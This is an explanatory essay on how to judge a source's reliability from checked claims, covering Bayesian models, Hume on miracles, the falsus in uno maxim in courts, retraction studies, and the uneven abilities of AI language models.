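Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and the expert would make it with probability 90% if it were true and 10% if it were false. If she makes it, the probability that it is true rises to 90%. Agreement from a second, equally good expert who worked independently would raise that to nearly 99%, while agreement from a follower who repeats whatever she says would leave it at 90%. Agreement from a follower who repeats 90% of her true claims and 60% of her false ones would raise it to 93%.

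David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this reasoning is not true in general. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He also offers a qualified defence of counting the experts on each side.

Jennifer Lackey also doubts that dependent opinions are worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses her argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer and Anna gives a different one. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, an onlooker has more evidence of Beth's ability than of Anna's. This is right, but it fits Goldman's formula, because someone who vets his source is more likely to copy a true answer than a false one, which makes the second fraction greater than 1. The formula gives a follower's opinion no weight only if he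 would have been just as likely to copy the expert when the expert was wrong.

Barnett nevertheless defends the view that completely dependent opinions add nothing. He imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because after hearing one of the millions, the onlooker can predict what the others will say. Barnett proposes a general test of dependence, by which an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from opinions one had already heard.

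### Subjects that offer no test

In some subjects, a novice can't check any of an expert's claims the way they could check a predicted eclipse. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject "obvious" if an ordinary adult can recognise success in it and "subtle" if only experts can. Axe-throwing is obvious, because a novice can see whether a supposed expert hits the target. He thinks particle physics is probably subtle. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor or a bomb works, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists.

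A subject that is subtle and has no such link to an obvious one is a "cognitive island". Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. An immoral person may not recognise good moral advice, and a jazz critic's mistakes don't cause visible failures like a collapsed bridge. He adds that some fields, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, resemble islands for a time because the links are so hard to follow.

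In some subjects, such as morality, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose an expert. Nguyen calls these subjects cognitive islands. He doesn't think experts are useless in them, since someone with fairly good moral judgement may find an adviser who improves it. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse. Each bad adviser strengthens the beliefs that led to the choice, and this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

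Nguyen also disputes a detail of Goldman's account, arguing that a forecast of rain is not esoteric when someone makes it, because everyone understands it and only has to wait to see whether it comes true. This objection seems hasty, since Goldman's term covers statements that a novice understands but can't yet assess. Nguyen is more convincing when he adds that many useful tests, such as hitting a target, don't involve statements at all.

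### Twenty correct claims out of twenty

Where tests do exist, we can calculate how much a good record supports the next claim. Suppose the driver starts with no idea how reliable her garage is and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the garage then gets *s* diagnoses right out of *n*, the probability that its next one is right is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

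After 20 correct diagnoses out of 20, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one will be correct at 21/22, or about 95%. With one ordinary mistake among the twenty, the estimate would be 20/22, or about 91%.

The starting assumption matters most when the record is short. After four correct diagnoses, the formula gives 5/6, or 83%. A listener who started out thinking the garage was equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 50% of the time would put the chance that the next diagnosis is right at 92%. After twenty correct diagnoses, both starting assumptions give about 95%.

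The 95% figure is an average over many possible garages, some of them considerably less accurate. A garage that is wrong 14% of the time would get 20 diagnoses in a row right about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only error rates above about 14%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 correct diagnoses in a row, and rates above 1% about 300.

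These sums apply to unchecked claims only if they resemble the checked ones in subject and difficulty. Suppose the garage is right about 98% of common faults and 60% of unusual ones. If nine in ten of the claims the driver can check are about common faults, 94% of those claims will be true. If only three in ten of the claims she can't check are about common faults, 71% of those will be true. Checking another thousand claims from the first group would make her more certain of the 94% figure, but it still wouldn't apply to the claims she can't check.

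The simplest way to make the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones is to choose at random which claims to check. Van Cleve's fridges and restrooms were not a random sample, and neither are the letters from satisfied customers that a garage displays. The same problem arises when developers publish an AI system's scores on test questions with known answers.

### A source that lies only when it is safe

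When some claims can't be checked at all, the checked ones can't be a random sample of all the claims, and a dishonest source can take advantage of this. Suppose a garage always repairs the fault that the driver complains about, because she would notice if it didn't, but often replaces sound parts that she will never see. A good record on the claims she can check is as likely from this garage as from an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so no number of successful repairs would help her tell them apart.

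A good record can still help her a little, because it rules out garages that are bad at repairs. In the table's invented example, the honest and the selectively dishonest garages are both right about 95% of the claims she can check, and the incompetent garage is right about half.

| Kind of garage | Right about unseen parts | Driver's estimate before any checks | Driver's estimate after 20 correct claims |
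|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| Incompetent | 50% | 30% | almost 0% |
| Selectively dishonest | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Her confidence in a claim about an unseen part should rise from 74% to 84%, and no number of further successful repairs will raise it higher. The successful repairs also make her *more* suspicious that the garage is selectively dishonest, because they rule out the innocent explanation for some of its possible errors.

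The driver would learn more from a check that the garage didn't expect. A consumer magazine could bring in a car with brake pads it knew were sound and ask whether they needed replacing. An honest garage would give the right answer 95% of the time and a selectively dishonest one 20% of the time, so a single correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If she learned of one such result, she could be 97% confident that the garage was honest, and after two, 99%. It would take more checks to catch a garage that cheated less often.

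The source must also be unable to tell when it is being checked. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars could have passed any number of those tests and still polluted more on the road. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

Delayed checks can help for the same reason. The driver could ask for her old brake pads and show them to another mechanic a year later. If the garage expected this, she would learn only how it behaves when it expects a check. Delayed checks are most informative when the source never imagined them. A medieval chronicler who recorded an eclipse did not know that astronomers would one day be able to calculate when it happened. Correct dates are good evidence that he was careful with dates, though he may still have lied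 about the king's enemies.

Neither kind of check is possible for a claim that can never be verified, such as the surviving sailor's story about the captain and the lifeboat. If a source knows which of its claims can never be verified, it can limit its lies to those. The listener then has to rely on other evidence, particularly about what the source would gain by lying.

### Judging the claim and the source together

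A listener can also learn about a source from claims that nobody has checked. If a stranger tells her that the earth is flat, she will immediately trust him less. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a model in which one report changes both the listener's belief in the claim and her estimate of the source's reliability.

The listener does not assign the source a single reliability. She spreads her belief over all the possible values from 0 to 1, giving more weight to those she thinks likelier. Let *p* be her probability for the claim before she hears it, and *r* the average of the possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. When the source makes the claim,

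new probability of the claim = *p* × *r* ÷ [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]

new weight on reliability *x* = old weight × [*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)] ÷ [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]

The second formula shifts weight towards the reliabilities that made the report more likely. These are the high ones if the listener thought the claim was probably true, and the low ones if she thought it was probably false.

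For the garage with twenty correct diagnoses, *r* is 21/22. Suppose the mechanic now tells the driver that mice have eaten her car's wiring, which she had thought only 1% likely. Her probability for the claim should rise to 17.5%, and her estimate of his reliability should fall from about 95% to 92%, even though nobody has checked the claim. If he had said something she already thought 80% likely, her estimate of his reliability would have risen by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

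People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of imaginary sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading each source's claim. In one scenario, the source recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected ones raised them by about 0.5.

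The researchers also compared Olsson and Angere's model with an earlier one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which an unreliable source is no better than a coin toss, so its claims should not change what anyone believes. In Olsson and Angere's model, a source can be worse than a coin toss, and its claims are then evidence for the opposite. In another experiment, with 99 people, a claim became less convincing when it came from an unreliable source such as a drug addict, which fits Olsson and Angere's model better. This is evidence of how people respond to unreliable sources, but not that they are right to respond that way.

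In Olsson and Angere's model, a listener who has no idea how reliable a source is and hears it say something she thinks is 80% likely should raise her estimate of its reliability from 50% to 60%. This is reasonable if her beliefs are mostly right. The worry for people on Nguyen's islands is that a listener whose beliefs are mostly wrong will come to trust the sources that share her errors and distrust those that could correct them. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies built on the model typically split into opposing camps.

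### Which record is the relevant one?

All of these calculations work only if the listener knows which past claims to count. Suppose the garage has been right about 20 of 20 starting problems but only 6 of 10 strange noises. The mechanic now says a grinding noise when the car starts means the starter motor will fail within a year. If the driver replaces the motor, she will never find out whether he was right.

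This claim is about both a starting problem and a noise. The formula for the next claim gives it a 95% chance of being true based on the garage's record on starting problems, 58% based on its record on noises, and 84% based on the two together. The estimate depends on which past claims the driver counts. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The driver could also count only the diagnoses that earned the garage money, or include those of other garages.

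A narrower class is usually more relevant but contains fewer cases. She might average the answers, but she would need to decide how much weight to give each one, and her evidence may not settle that either. Some philosophers conclude that different degrees of trust can be reasonable on the same evidence. Others reply that she should suspend judgement.

She may not need to resolve this to act. If a breakdown would cost her £400 and a new motor costs £200, replacing the old one makes sense at either 58% or 95%. If the new motor costs £300, replacement makes sense at 95% but not at 58%, so she has a good reason to ask another garage.

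A source's record is hardest to apply to claims that nobody can check, because the most relevant evidence would be its accuracy on other claims of that kind, and none of those have been checked either. The listener has to rely on its record on other kinds of claim, so she needs a reason to think that its accuracy carries over. For instance, the source might use the same method for both kinds and have no more to gain from lying about one than the other.

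### Hume on miracles

In 1748, David Hume considered whether a witness's record of truthfulness should lead us to believe him when he says he saw a dead man come back to life. Hume argued that the evidence against such an event is as strong as evidence from experience can be, because people have always found that the dead stay dead. He concluded that we should believe the witness only if it would be even more miraculous for his testimony to be false.

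Suppose a listener puts the chance that an event happened at one in a million. A witness says it did, and he has been right in all 20 of his claims that she has checked. His report multiplies the odds by 21, which raises the probability to about 1 in 48,000. He is still far more likely to be lying or mistaken.

John Earman criticised Hume's argument in a book published in 2000. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) describes two of his points. The first is that past experience can never reduce the probability of an exception to zero. After *n* ordinary events and no exceptions, the rule we used for the garage gives the next event a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being an exception. This is 1/22 after twenty events and about one in a billion after a billion.

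Earman also points out that we need to know the chance that the witness would make this particular false claim, which may be much lower than his overall error rate. Suppose a newspaper prints the correct winning lottery number 99% of the time, and it reports that ticket 482,113 has won out of a million tickets. The chance of that ticket winning was one in a million. But if the newspaper had made a mistake, it could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the chance of its printing this one by mistake was about one in a hundred million. The report is therefore 99% likely to be true. The calculation for the resurrection treated the witness's claim as the answer to a yes-or-no question, where there is only one way to be wrong.

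*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew 2025) argues that a claim does not lower a witness's credibility if it is improbable only because it is so specific. The newspaper had no more reason to print that number by mistake than any other. But a man who says that he has won the lottery himself might be joking or boasting, and people who joke or boast tend to make such claims. Reports of miracles are more like this man's claim. People have been making them for thousands of years, sometimes to promote a religion, so a false report of a resurrection is much less surprising than a particular misprint. Hume's conclusion therefore still holds for most single witnesses despite Earman's point, but it depends on why people report miracles as well as on how rare miracles are.

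McGrew argues that when a witness loses credibility by saying something improbable, agreement from other independent witnesses can restore it. In Olsson and Angere's model, the probability of the mechanic's claim about the mice rose to 17.5%, while his estimated reliability fell to 92%. If a second mechanic with an equally good record independently says the same thing, the claim's probability rises to 82% and the first mechanic's estimated reliability recovers to about 95%. Similarly, five independent witnesses who each multiplied the odds by 21 would make the one-in-a-million resurrection about 80% likely. If four of them had only heard the story from the fifth, its probability would still be 1 in 48,000.

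Palonen goes further and argues that even one witness may be enough to make a miracle as likely as not. Most of our evidence about ordinary events is testimony. If many people report ordinary events and nobody reports an exception, that suggests exceptions are rare, but also that people rarely invent them. As ordinary reports accumulate in his model, the two probabilities fall at about the same rate, so when somebody does report an exception, the chance that it is true approaches 50%. If three earlier reports of exceptions have turned out to be false, the chance is still about 20%.

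This depends on the reference class. Palonen assumes that people are as likely to be wrong about uncommon events as about common ones, and he says that anyone who assumes otherwise needs clear grounds. Such grounds often exist, since a witness is more likely to gain followers by reporting a resurrection than by reporting that a dead man stayed dead. If people in this witness's position invent miracles ten times as often as people in general, Palonen's 50% probability that the report is true falls to about 9%.

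## Does one proven falsehood discredit everything else a source says?

If a witness invented a resurrection, most listeners would distrust him on other subjects too. English judges made this a rule in the treason trials of the late seventeenth century. Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), they presumed that a witness who had lied in one part of his evidence was unreliable in the rest. They had reason to worry about liars. In 1678 Titus Oates made up a Catholic plot to kill Charles II, and courts that believed him and his fellow informers sent more than a dozen innocent people to their deaths.

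At first the rule was mandatory. Lord Ellenborough, England's chief justice, rejected that version in 1809, saying that a man who had sworn falsely about one fact might still feel bound by an oath afterwards. By then, English judges had begun telling juries that they could distrust such a witness but did not have to.

In the United States, Justice Joseph Story kept the rule mandatory but narrowed it. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), a Supreme Court case about captured Spanish cargo, he excused discrepancies on minor points that an honest witness might misremember. But if a witness was wrong about something he could hardly be mistaken about, such as the country of his birth, Story thought courts had to apply the maxim. This is a sensible way to recognise a lie, because an honest person would rarely make such an error.

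John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence in the early twentieth century, wanted to abolish the maxim. He thought jurors already knew that they may disbelieve a liar, and that the claim that they must do so was plainly false. He complained that lawyers used the maxim to win new trials over trivial points.

### Mistakes and lies in asylum cases

The maxim survives today mainly in American immigration courts, where judges use it to decide cases that are very hard to check. An asylum seeker is often the only available witness to what happened in a foreign police station, so the judge may have to rely entirely on whether the rest of the story holds up.

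Henry Kadia, from Cameroon's English-speaking minority, said he had been arrested many times and tortured for his politics. An immigration judge did not believe him, partly because he had given dates twenty days apart for the same arrest. The judge also noticed that Kadia's written statement and a supporting affidavit both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", and suspected Kadia had forged the affidavit.

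A shared mistake can be strong evidence of copying. If only one writer in a thousand would make it independently, finding it in both documents multiplies the odds of forgery by about a thousand. But in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, Posner (2007) found that the shared error, "die heart", was a common variant in Cameroon. If half of the writers there used it, the coincidence would only double the odds of forgery.

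Posner ordered a new hearing because the immigration judge had treated innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations as material lies, meaning lies that bear on what the court has to decide. The judge had also said that it made no difference whether Kadia's story was exaggerated or completely untrue. Posner disagreed, since a man the police had arrested three times rather than six could still have good reason to fear going home. Posner did not conclude that Kadia was telling the truth, and said that other inconsistencies might have justified disbelieving him.

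The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been more willing to accept the maxim. *Li v. Holder* (Bea, 2013) held that an immigration judge may, but need not, disbelieve everything a witness says if the witness has knowingly lied about something material. Enying Li said that Chinese officials had forced her to have an abortion, and that police had later detained her for attending a church that met in private homes. She said she had not been baptised because the church first required six to twelve months' attendance, but she also said she had attended for nineteen months. She also contradicted herself about when and why she got her passport. Neither problem concerned the abortion, but the court allowed the immigration judge to reject that claim as well.

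Bea argued that without the rule, asylum seekers would make as many claims as they could, hoping one would escape contradiction. This is a good reason not to judge each claim as if a different person had made it. But the rule applies only to conscious lies, and Li's answers could have come from confusion about dates or about what her church expected. Judge Morgan Christen dissented, objecting that the decision let doubts about one claim count against another.

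*Ani v. Bondi* (Bress, 2025) involved a clearer lie. Daniel Ani, a Nigerian, admitted in a signed statement that he had agreed to pay a woman $7,000 to marry him so that he could stay in the United States. He later sought asylum and denied in court that the marriage was a fraud. The immigration judge found much of his account of persecution believable and consistent, and a Nigerian newspaper had reported that he had escaped from the police in 2004. The judge still disbelieved him because of the marriage, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision.

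Bress held that the maxim had survived both a 2005 statute that tells judges to consider all the circumstances and a 2021 decision enforcing it. A typing error cannot defeat a claim, and a careless mistake about a side issue does not show that the witness is lying about what matters. Deliberately deceiving immigration officials can be enough by itself to defeat a claim. An applicant could in theory overcome that deception with other evidence, but Ani's lawyers could not point to a case in which anyone had.

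The court has continued to apply this rule in unpublished decisions, which do not bind later judges. In *Chen v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit counted false statements about education and employment in an old visa application against a man who said China had persecuted him for his Christianity. In June the Ninth Circuit (2026) cited *Ani* when it turned down another Chinese applicant, Xiang Zhang Cao. But only someone whose job is to find the facts can use the maxim. In *Yang v. Lynch*, Chhabria (2016) ruled that the immigration appeals board could not use it to refuse to reopen a case. A U.S. Department of Justice overview describes continuing disagreement among the federal appeals courts about how serious an inconsistency has to be.

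Indian courts reject the maxim that one falsehood discredits all of a witness's evidence. In *Ugar Ahir And Ors. vs The State Of Bihar*, Subba Rao (1964) observed that hardly any witness gives evidence without some untruth or embellishment, so judges have to work out which parts are true. In *Raja @ Rajinder v. State of Haryana* (2015), the court believed a witness who said he had seen the accused men carrying a bundle, although he had exaggerated and changed his account of when the arrest took place. The court said it would discard all of a witness's evidence only when truth and falsehood were too entangled to separate.

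The Supreme Court of India (2023) repeated that the maxim does not apply in Indian courts. In that case, the lower court had believed injured eyewitnesses about one killing but not about another. In 2025, the legal news site Verdictum reported that the Supreme Court had called the maxim "at best, a rule of caution".

### What a single error should cost

Subba Rao's observation about witnesses also applies to careful sources that never lie. If a source is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 33% in its next 20 claims and 87% in its next 100. Applying the maxim to honest mistakes would therefore mean rejecting every encyclopedia.

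An error still tells us something, because careless sources make more of them. Say that 80% of sources are careful and get 2% of their claims wrong, while the other 20% are careless and get 30% wrong. A listener who knows nothing else about a source should expect 92.4% of its claims to be true (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70). If she checks one claim and finds it false, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the source is careful as

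0.8 × 0.02 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 21%

and she should now expect only about 76% of its other claims to be true. But if that error is the only one in 20 claims she has checked, she should trust the source *more* than she did at the start.

| What the listener has checked | Chance that the source is careful | Expected accuracy of its next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 92% |
| 1 claim, which was false | 21% | 76% |
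| 20 claims, 1 of them false | 99% | 98% |
| 20 claims, 2 of them false | 88% | 95% |
| 20 claims, 3 of them false | 27% | 77% |

A careless source's claim is 15 times as likely to be false as a careful source's (0.30 ÷ 0.02), but a careful source's claim is only 1.4 times as likely to be true as a careless source's (0.98 ÷ 0.70). So it takes about eight correct claims to make up for one error. With these figures, trust is slow to build and quick to lose, as people often feel it is. The sudden drop between two errors and three is less realistic. It happens because the example allows only two kinds of source, while real sources differ by degrees.

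The listener's estimate never falls below 70%, no matter how many errors she finds, because even the careless sources are right 70% of the time. Honest carelessness can make a source much less useful, but it cannot justify rejecting everything it says.

The listener also needs to know how many claims somebody checked to find the error. If a critic of a long report says one of its figures is wrong, readers may react as if he had checked only that one. He may have checked twenty and not mentioned that the other nineteen were correct. Using the probabilities above, readers' confidence in the rest of the report should then be 98%, not 76%. Lawyers, political opponents and rival scholars have reason to publicise the errors they find and ignore the claims that turned out to be true.

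### When the maxim nearly holds

A deliberate lie is much worse evidence about a source than a mistake. Suppose two sources in a hundred are fabricators. They lie in half of the claims that anyone checks, and only half of what they say is true. The other 98 are the same mixture of careful and careless sources as before, and tell a deliberate lie only once in a thousand claims. One proven lie then raises the chance that a source is a fabricator from 2% to 91%, and lowers the expected accuracy of its other claims from about 92% to 54%, which is barely better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

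A good record on other claims may not restore trust in a source that has lied. As the example of the selectively dishonest garage showed, a clever liar tells the truth wherever someone might check. A lie discovered by accident is therefore stronger evidence about the source's honesty than many claims that passed routine checks.

Even a known liar's statements aren't evidence that the opposite is true. McGrew argues this in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* using the example of Henry, a character invented by the philosopher Robert Fogelin. At dinner parties Henry tells stories about meeting famous people, such as Woody Allen in a bookshop and Desmond Tutu on a flight to London. No one ever proves a story false, but his friends gradually stop believing him.

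McGrew assumes a 1% chance that each meeting happened and a 1% chance that Henry is an extravagant liar. If a meeting happened, or if Henry is a liar, there is an 80% chance that he will tell the story. To keep the example simple, an honest Henry never tells a false story.

| After Henry has told | Chance that he is a liar | Chance that any one story he has told is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | – |
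| One story | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| Two stories | about 99% | about 2% |
| Three stories | about 99.99% | just over 1% |

The first story makes it more likely both that Henry met Woody Allen and that Henry is a liar, because either would explain why he told it. The second story makes lying a better explanation, because it would account for both stories, whereas if Henry is honest, two separate unlikely meetings must have happened. By the third story, his friends give each meeting the same 1% chance they would have given it if he had said nothing. The chance does not fall below 1%, because even a liar occasionally meets someone famous.

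In McGrew's model, if Henry's friends could prove that he made up the first story, they would know at once that he was a liar, and his next story would leave the chance of that meeting at 1%. This is the best case for the maxim, though "false in one thing, worthless in everything" would be more accurate. It also assumes that honest people never tell such stories by mistake, but an honest Henry with poor eyesight might take a stranger for Woody Allen.

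How much a lie discredits a source's other claims also depends on why the source told it. McGrew notes that a man who plays a practical joke at a birthday party has not shown that he tells falsehoods in more serious settings. A child who lies about eating the biscuits might still be reliable about where she left her shoes. The lie discredits other claims that the same motive could have produced. Ani had such a motive, because both the marriage and the asylum claim would have let him stay in the country.

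But a man with a real fear of persecution also wants to stay, and he might buy a marriage out of desperation. The fraud counts against Ani's story only to the extent that an impostor would be more likely to commit it. If a real refugee were half as likely as an impostor to do so, a judge who had found Ani's story 80% likely should lower that to 67%. If he were only a quarter as likely, she should lower it to 50%. The immigration judge did note that Ani chose the fraudulent marriage when he could have applied for asylum, and applied only years later. That is stronger evidence against his story than the lie alone, though it falls well short of showing that nothing happened to him in Nigeria.

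Sometimes other claims fail because they depended on the false one. When travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he described, everything he said he had seen there that day was discredited, even for someone who thought him otherwise honest. The same thing happened in *Ugar Ahir*. The witnesses had said that seven men chased a cyclist and beat him to death with clubs and bladed weapons, and that they themselves were bystanders who tried to stop it. The lower courts rejected the start of the chase, the clubs and the claim to be bystanders, but convicted four of the men on what remained. Subba Rao freed them, saying that the courts had rejected the substance of the testimony and kept the worthless parts.

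Evidence that does not depend on the liar's word still counts. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, endorsed a version of the maxim in 2007 but said that a false document may "infect" only the uncorroborated part of an applicant's evidence. Bea discusses a case from another court in which a judge had disbelieved a Chinese woman's story of religious persecution. That finding did not settle her later claim based on the one-child policy, because nobody disputed that she had two children.

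### Augustine on scripture

Long before English courts used the maxim, Augustine of Hippo worried that one falsehood would undermine trust in the whole Bible. In a letter to Jerome written around 395 (Letter 28), he objected to Jerome's reading of the passage in Galatians where Paul says he rebuked Peter to his face. Jerome thought the two apostles had staged the quarrel for the benefit of their followers, which would mean that Paul's account of it was not quite honest. Augustine argued that if readers accept even one well-meant falsehood in scripture, anyone who finds a passage hard to believe or obey can say that the author knew it was untrue and wrote it out of duty.

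The argument is about useful lies, and it has considerable force against them. A copyist's error in a number gives readers no excuse for ignoring the commandment against adultery, but an author willing to deceive people for their own good might have done so in any passage meant to improve them. One could answer that readers can look for a motive in each passage, as judges do with witnesses, and that an author has less reason to lie about someone's ancestors than about a public quarrel between apostles. Augustine would probably have replied that readers would find a motive wherever they wanted one.

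In *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* (I.19), Augustine also describes non-Christians who know from reason and experience about the movements of the stars, eclipses, animals and plants. If they hear a Christian talk nonsense about these subjects and attribute it to scripture, he asks, how could they believe the same books about the resurrection of the dead and the hope of eternal life?

The listeners can check what the Christian says about eclipses but not what he says about the resurrection, so they judge the second by the first, as any novice has to. Augustine thinks they are wrong to blame the books for their reader's ignorance. This complaint is fair if the Christian misread them, but an outsider who has not studied the text may have no way to tell whether he did.

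People can also disagree about how far errors about nature should count against a book's claims about the resurrection. An ordinary author who knew nothing about astronomy might still be an honest witness to something he saw in Jerusalem. But if people believe the book because they think God guaranteed every sentence, an error about the stars removes their reason for believing the rest.

Claiming infallibility is risky because a single error can greatly reduce trust in everything else a source says. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a book is infallible, and thinks that if it isn't, it is an ordinary book that is right 60% of the time. She should be 96% confident in any sentence (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6). If she becomes certain that one sentence is false, she knows the book is not infallible, and her confidence in the others should fall to 60%. If she had thought the book was only very careful,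 one error would have lowered her confidence much less.

If a reader trusts a book because it is supposed to be free of error, finding one mistake would reduce her confidence most in the claims she could never check. After confirming a thousand of its statements about kings and cities, she still has excellent evidence that it is accurate about those subjects, but she has no such record for its statements about the afterlife.

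Defenders of an infallible source therefore have good reason to deny that any apparent error is real. Augustine later told Jerome (Letter 82) that when something in scripture seemed untrue, he assumed that the manuscript was faulty, that the translator had misunderstood, or that he had misunderstood it himself. All three do happen. But a reader who always chooses one of these explanations will never find an error, even if the book contains some, so her failure to find one is no evidence that the book is infallible.

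### How scientists treat authors of retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, formally withdrawing it because of fraud or serious error, researchers can measure how far doubts about that paper spread to an author's other work. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Susan Feng Lu and colleagues compared the earlier papers of authors who had a retraction with closely matched papers by other authors. After the retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched papers. Citations did not fall in this way when the authors had reported the error themselves.

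In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger found that after a scientist had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, non-retracted work fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but not when it followed an honest mistake. This is roughly what we would expect if readers were revising their opinion of the author, since an eminent scientist has more reputation to lose.

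If scientists followed the maxim, citations would fall by much more than 10%. But citations are a poor measure of belief. People cite papers they disagree with, and a scientist who no longer trusts an author may keep citing a well-known result because everyone else does. Self-reported errors are also hard to compare with other retractions, since authors who come forward may have made smaller mistakes.

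Still, listeners have a good reason to be lenient with authors who correct themselves. If the careful sources in the earlier example reported 60% of their own errors and the careless ones only 5%, a careful source would be almost as likely as a careless one to report an error of its own (0.02 × 0.60 against 0.30 × 0.05). A self-reported error should therefore lower a listener's expectation of the source's accuracy only from 92% to 91%, whereas an error she found herself lowered it to 76%.

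Later studies suggest that readers are less discerning when they have to decide whom to blame. Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues reported in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019) that when a team's paper was retracted, the earlier work of its eminent members lost few citations, while that of less eminent members lost many, especially if they had worked with someone famous. Readers may suppose that the junior scientist made the mistake. That could be true on average, but innocent junior authors still suffer much of the harm. Shahan Ali Memon and colleagues found in 2025 that authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, especially if they were inexperienced or the retraction had attracted wide attention. These studies all concern human authors, and people may react differently to a machine's errors.

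Doubt can spread from a poor source to a good one in other ways. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) asked 60 Americans to imagine that petty cash had gone missing from their business, with a 50% chance that somebody had stolen it. One employee was good at noticing wrongdoing, and his report of a theft should have made them 90% sure. When a much less observant colleague independently said the same, this should have risen to 93%, but on the whole people became less sure than after the first report alone. They may have been averaging the two witnesses. An honest witness's evidence should stay as strong as it was even when a known liar agrees with it.

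### Forgetting on the next page

People also fail to learn from errors they notice in a source. In a 2002 talk called *Why Speculate?*, the novelist Michael Crichton described finding a newspaper article full of mistakes about a subject he knew well, then turning the page and reading about foreign affairs as if the paper were more accurate there. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he joked, a famous name would make it seem more important.

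Crichton complained that people forget *falsus in uno* when they read the news, but the maxim is too strong for newspapers. His evidence was an anecdote, and different people write the physics and foreign pages. How much an error in one should lower our trust in the other depends on what they share. If the same careless editors handle both, a false physics story should lower confidence in the next page from 92% to 76%, using the earlier figures. If each reporter's accuracy is independent, confidence should stay at 92%. A reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should be about 84% confident.

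Crichton was right that a reader who finds errors in one newspaper article should remember them when reading the next. An expert who happens to read an article about her own subject provides an unusually good check on the newspaper, because it did not choose the article for her to test. She should still make sure she has found an error rather than a simplification she dislikes.

Scientists may often overlook retractions. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in which biomedical papers cited work that had already been retracted. Only about 5% showed any sign that the citing authors knew. Some of the other passages may have relied on parts of a paper that were still sound, but most of their readers would not have learned about the retraction.

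The opposite mistake is to conclude that everything a source says is true because part of it is. A long report from a good source is still quite likely to contain an error. If each of ten independent claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A dishonest source can also include true details because they are easy to check. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. Many of the entries matched the historical record because the forger, Konrad Kujau, had copied them from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. Genuine diaries would have matched the record too, so these details did little to show whether the diaries were real. Kujau had also copied some of the book's mistakes, which a real diarist would have had no reason to make.

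## How well do an AI system's checked answers predict its unchecked ones?

An AI system's checked answers predict its unchecked ones less well than a person's do. People learn a trade in roughly the same order, and those who can do the hard jobs can nearly always do the easy ones. A driver who has watched her mechanic rebuild a gearbox can therefore usually trust him to change a tyre, and if he had made a mess of the tyre, she would usually be right to keep him away from the gearbox. AI systems learn differently, and one can solve the hardest problem in an exam but miss a problem that most of the students got right.

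### Uneven abilities

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people draw these inferences. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The survey collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tests, in subjects from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. Wrong answers affected them more than right ones, with a 46% chance of revising a prediction after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, as estimated by a small model the researchers trained on the survey.

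The researchers then scored eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect of them, with 1 as a perfect score. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, at 0.57. When errors were penalized heavily, as would suit someone who relies on a model only when 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. The best model scored only 0.392 on that measure, so the differences are small, and all eight models are now old.

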